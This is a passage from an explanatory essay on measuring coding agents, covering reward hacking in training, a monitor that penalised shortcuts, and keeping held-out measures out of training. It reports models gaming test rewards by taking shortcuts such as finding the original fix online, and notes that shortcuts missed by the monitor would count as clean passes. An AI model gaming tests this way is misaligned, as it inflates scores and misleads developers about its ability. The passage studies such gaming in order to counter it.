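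Models can also learn to game test rewards. The Qwen Team found that a model trained on test results often looked for shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. The team added a monitor that penalised these shortcuts during training. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests with a shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so the original model's test score had overstated its ability. The new figures may still be too favourable, because the same monitor penalised and counted the shortcuts, and any it missed would count as clean passes. The team reduced this risk by regularly searching for new shortcuts and adding them to the monitor.

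### Keeping some measures out of training

A score can rise because the code got better or because the agent got better at exploiting the score. To tell which, developers need a held-out measure, meaning one that played no part in training. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for clean MyPy reports. If blinded maintainers then accept more of its patches, the code has probably improved. If the reports improve but acceptance stays flat, the reward has produced little that maintainers value. For this reason, *Beyond Passing Tests* recommends reporting gains on measures independent of a technique's own signal.

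An obvious objection to keeping follow-on trials out of training is that measuring a problem doesn't fix it. If these trials are the best available measure of maintainability, developers will have to train on a worse one, and agents will keep writing code that is hard to extend. Holding a measure out of training also doesn't fully protect it, because developers can still use it to choose which model to release. Suppose a developer trains ten equally good versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a held-out measure with a standard error of 3 points. On average, the winner will score about 4.6 points above the typical version through luck alone. Choosing releases this way optimizes for the measure much less strongly than training on it would, but the effect accumulates with every release.

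The reply is strongest for measures that take little effort to run. Withholding linter warnings from training to preserve them as evidence makes little sense, because they were weak evidence to begin with. The reply is weaker for measures that take more effort. *The Verification Horizon* describes expert review as faithful to what people want and resistant to gaming, but impossible to scale to the volume that training needs. Expert review is therefore a poor reward but a good held-out measure, since a few hundred reviews are enough to estimate an acceptance rate. Follow-on trials fall somewhere in between. A developer could train on some kinds of change, such as new features, and test on others, such as changed business rules.

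The held-out measure should fail in different ways from the reward, as a person's review or an attempt to change the code does. Splitting one measure's rubric questions between training and evaluation is less useful. If a judge gives confident explanations higher scores, it will do so on both sets of questions, and both scores will rise together. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers will also have to replace measures as agents learn to exploit them. An old held-out measure can become part of the reward once a new one has replaced it.

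Teams that use agents but don't train them face a smaller version of the same choice. An agent that sees a check's result will revise its code until the check passes. This is useful, but a pass is then weaker evidence of the qualities the check was meant to indicate. A team can give its agents the linter and structural checks but withhold the monthly module reviews and a few follow-on tasks. It usually can't find out which public metrics a vendor used in training, so the safest measures to trust are those based on its own code and reviewers' verdicts.
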